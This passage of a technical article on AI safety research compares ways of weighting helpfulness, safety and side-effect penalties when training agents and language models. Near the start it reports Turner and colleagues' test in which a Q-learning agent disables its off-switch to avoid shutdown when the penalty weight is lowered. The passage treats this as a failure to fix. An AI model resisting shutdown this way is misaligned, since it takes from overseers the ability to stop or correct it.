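Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, which removed every option and incurred a penalty of λ. The agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can seemingly lower λ until the agent becomes effective. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. The rule works in that test, because the agent succeeded at λ = 0.67 and caused side effects only at small values of λ.

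Another of their tests is a counterexample. The agent would be shut down before it could reach the goal unless it disabled an off-switch within two steps. The best outcome was to accept the shutdown. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it also failed to finish any task. Someone lowering λ would have seen the agent go from idle to disabling its off-switch.

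The penalty failed to capture the harm because it compared outcomes only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues explain this using a single extra reward for staying switched on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the agent stays on forever, but if it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next. The two choices differ by only 1 point out of about 249 at their discount rate, so the penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.004λ. No useful value of λ could fix this, but a version of the penalty that compared outcomes nine steps ahead captured the effect of the shutdown and passed all five tests at λ = 0.67.

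A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), used just one random reward in larger environments, and the agent still completed its task while avoiding many side effects. The penalty weight λ still depends on the units of the main reward, though. Turner and colleagues prove that if the main reward is multiplied by any factor, λ must be multiplied by the same factor to keep the best policy unchanged.

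Lowering a penalty gradually is still sensible when the developer can test every model safely before release, because a harmful first result then wastes only a training run. But a KL penalty can make the start of the harmful range look harmless. If A gradually replaces C, average helpfulness rises from 0 to 1 when the model gives the dangerous answer one time in ten, so the developer has to read the responses that produced the first improvement.

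### Requiring a level instead of setting a weight

A developer who wants at least 4 points of safety can require that level and maximize helpfulness subject to it. Unlike a weight, the requirement is stated in points of safety, so its meaning is clear. If training meets the requirement, a developer who enters 3.9 instead of 4 gets a model at most 0.1 points below the intended minimum.

The difficulty is getting the training algorithm to meet the requirement. In a follow-up to their post on tuning, Korshunova and Degrave compare several methods on the same toy problem. Using the right multiplier, calculated in advance and kept fixed, still amounts to a weighted sum, so some runs on the dented front failed to meet the requirement. Another method improves the constrained goal alone until it meets the requirement, then turns to the main goal. This worked on both fronts, but each phase can undo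 the other's progress, and the method is hard to use when small random batches give noisy estimates of safety. The usual multiplier method kept swinging back and forth in the dent, as it did in the patrol task.

The method they recommend, which they credit to a 1988 paper by Platt and Barr, adds damping. In terms of rewards, training uses

$$\text{weight on safety} = \lambda + c\,(\text{required safety}-\text{actual safety})$$

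where λ follows the usual rule, rising after a violation, falling otherwise and stopping at zero.

The multiplier λ depends on accumulated violations, so it is often still high when the model has become safe enough. The damping term, with strength c, depends on the current violation and lowers the weight as soon as safety passes the required level.

Damping can hold a model inside a dent, which a fixed weight can't do. In a dent, each additional point of safety requires giving up less helpfulness than the one before, so if the model drifts slightly toward safety, a fixed weight keeps pushing it the same way until it reaches the end. Damping lowers the weight on safety by c for each extra point. If the weight falls faster than the helpfulness lost per point, the model comes back.

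If training stays on the front, c only has to exceed the front's curvature. On the quarter circle that curves inward between C and A, c must exceed about 0.28 in the middle and 1.2 where safety is 1 point. Korshunova and Degrave used 10 on their own problem. They say damping affects only the speed of training, not the solution, which is true once the damping is strong enough.

Before using the sample code for safety, developers should change it to stop the combined weight on safety from going below zero. When the model is already safer than required and λ is zero, the damping term makes this weight negative, so training rewards the model for becoming less safe. This makes no difference if training for helpfulness would lower safety to the required level anyway.

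*Safe RLHF* updates the logarithm of the multiplier instead:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\text{average harm}-\text{limit})$$

This update keeps λ positive, but Korshunova and Degrave advise against such formulas because λ should be able to reach exactly zero. λ also recovers slowly after a long safe period. With a constant violation, it takes about 100 times as many updates to climb from 0.01 to 1 as from 0.5 to 1. A developer who uses this update should keep λ from getting very small.

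A constraint can also produce jumps. If A, B and C are the only policies available and the model can't randomize between them, requiring 4 safety points selects B, but requiring 4.1 selects C, and helpfulness falls from 4 to 0. This error at least reduces helpfulness rather than safety. If the model can randomize and the requirement applies to its average, it can be more helpful than B by giving A's dangerous answer 60% of the time and refusing the rest. If a single dangerous answer matters, the requirement has to apply to each response. The safety score also has to be right, because the algorithm will enforce the required level even if the score is a bad measure of safety.

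Not every method that adjusts weights during training gives this kind of control. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that grows when the latest model extends the known Pareto front. The factor is the same for every response, so the group normalization in standard GRPO should cancel it. In their GRPO runs with Qwen3-8B on math problems, average accuracy with and without the factor differed by less than 2 percentage points. Their second method, meant for developers who have no preferences to specify, moves weight toward the goals that seem to contribute most to learning, so training sets the final balance instead of the developer.

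### Scoring the goal that is furthest behind

The Chebyshev rule, which judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score, can select a compromise inside a dent. With an ideal of 10 on both goals and equal weights, it picks B:

| Policy | Weighted sum | Shortfall on first goal | Shortfall on second goal | Largest shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
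| B (4, 4) | 4 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| C (0, 10) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The behavior switches to C at w = 0.375 and to A at w = 0.625, so a developer who aims for 0.5 can be off by 0.12 in either direction without changing the behavior.

The developer's estimate of the ideal score can also flip the result. If the developer believes that the best possible score on the first goal is 14 instead of 10, B's largest shortfall rises to 5 and B ties with A. With any higher estimate, A wins. To find the true ideal, the developer would have to train a separate model for each goal, and even those models might not reach it.

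The rule also ignores everything except the worst goal. A policy that scored 4 and 9 would get the same largest shortfall as B, although it is clearly better. Taking the maximum also makes the score change direction abruptly where two shortfalls are equal, which complicates gradient-based training. A smooth version fixes both problems by replacing the maximum with

$$\mu \log\left(e^{\,\text{first weighted shortfall}/\mu} + e^{\,\text{second weighted shortfall}/\mu}\right)$$

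For two goals, *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) bounds the smoothed maximum at no more than 0.69μ above the true maximum. As μ grows, the rule reverts to a weighted sum, according to *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. With equal weights, B is the best of the three policies only when μ is below about 6.1.

If the policy can randomize between A and C and the rule applies to its averages, the best probability of behaving like A is

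$$p = w + \frac{\mu}{10}\,\log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.55 therefore raises p from 50% to 57% at μ = 1, to 75% at μ = 10 and to 95% at μ = 20. Too much smoothing brings the flip back. More generally, *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that each set of positive weights has exactly one best outcome under the smooth rule when the achievable averages form a convex shape with flat sides, as they do when the policy can randomize. This excludes the ties that cause the weighted sum to jump, but one outcome can still come from very different mixtures of responses.

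In reinforcement learning, Chebyshev scores don't add up from step to step. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by training on a weighted sum whose inner weights keep shifting toward the goal that is furthest behind. This resembles a multiplier method, and the guarantee likewise covers a mixture of policies rather than the final policy. They leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open question.

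*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the smooth version in simulations of a city that has to divide limited resources among competing demands. The smooth version was the most robust rule on strongly dented fronts. The ideal scores were unknown, so the experiments used an estimate that changed during training. This could affect which policy wins, since an error of 4 points was enough to change the winner in the three-policy example. The benchmark also scores how consistently results follow the stated weights. On large problems, a network designed for graphs covered more of the front than a standard one but sometimes followed the weights less faithfully, so good coverage does not guarantee that changing the weights will change behavior as intended.

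A developer can combine Chebyshev scoring with a safety constraint. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers only policies that meet the safety requirements, then uses smooth Chebyshev scoring to choose among them. It proves that varying the weights reaches every best trade-off in the safe set. If the algorithm enforces the constraint, an error in the weights can change the balance between the remaining goals but can't lower safety below the required level.

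### A dial that works after training

All of these methods need a new training run for each setting, whereas parameter averaging needs only one run per goal. A developer can train one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for safety, then average their parameters in any proportion. Ramé and colleagues proposed this in *Rewarded soups* (2023) and tested it on tasks that included summarization, image captioning and simulated walking. The averaged models usually scored above the straight line between the two original models' scores, and often came close to models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards.

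The method did much worse in some of *SURF*'s tests. The table compares it with training at evenly spaced weights. Hypervolume is shown relative to the result with the adjusted weights from *SURF*'s own procedure. The gap ratio is the largest gap between neighboring outcomes divided by the smallest.

| Test | Hypervolume, averaging | Hypervolume, even weights | Gap ratio, averaging | Gap ratio, even weights |
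|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 80% | 47% | 1.0 | 17 |
| Fishing and wood collecting | 100% | 100% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Mountain car | 30% | 80% | 490 | 75 |
| Reddit summaries | 19% | 93% | 161 | 5.9 |

On Deep Sea Treasure, averaging gave almost perfectly even spacing, but the outcomes lay below the front. On the summaries, most of the change occurred between one pair of settings, and the models in between were poor. *SURF* suggests that the small model and short training may be the cause. Averaging requires the two specialists to stay similar enough for the models between them to work, and nobody can guarantee this in advance for a neural network. Starting both specialists from the same model helps.

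Averaging two models' parameters would not soften a flip, even under ideal conditions. Suppose it also averaged their log-odds of complying. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's log-odds change linearly with w, so mixing the two specialists in the proportion w would reproduce the best policy at weight w. The comply-or-refuse chatbot would still go from 10% to 90% compliance as w changed by 0.11. But averaging would let the developer test a hundred settings in an afternoon and see exactly where the flip occurred.

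Another option is to train one model that takes the weights as an input. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that such models tend to ignore the weights and settle on one average behavior. To prevent this, they take two nearby sets of weights, ω and ω′, and add a penalty of

$$\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\omega \,\|\, \pi_{\omega'}) - \alpha \times \text{distance between } \omega \text{ and } \omega'\right)^2$$

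This penalizes the model for behaving either too similarly or too differently at the two settings. If compliance were 1% at one setting and 99% at the next, the KL divergence between them would be 4.5 nats, far above a small target. The term could discourage flips, although Ambadkar and colleagues designed it for the opposite problem, behavior that changes too little. It can't enforce an even pace of change at every scale. When the distance between settings halves, the target also halves, but the KL divergence of a smoothly changing policy falls to a quarter.

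On simulated control tasks, their single network covered the front better than collections of up to 200 separate networks. It still learns from weighted sums, which favor the extremes over a compromise that lies in a dent in the front. Its behavior can also flip on a particular input even if it covers the front well. The developer can check for such a flip without further training by giving the network the same input at hundreds of different weights.
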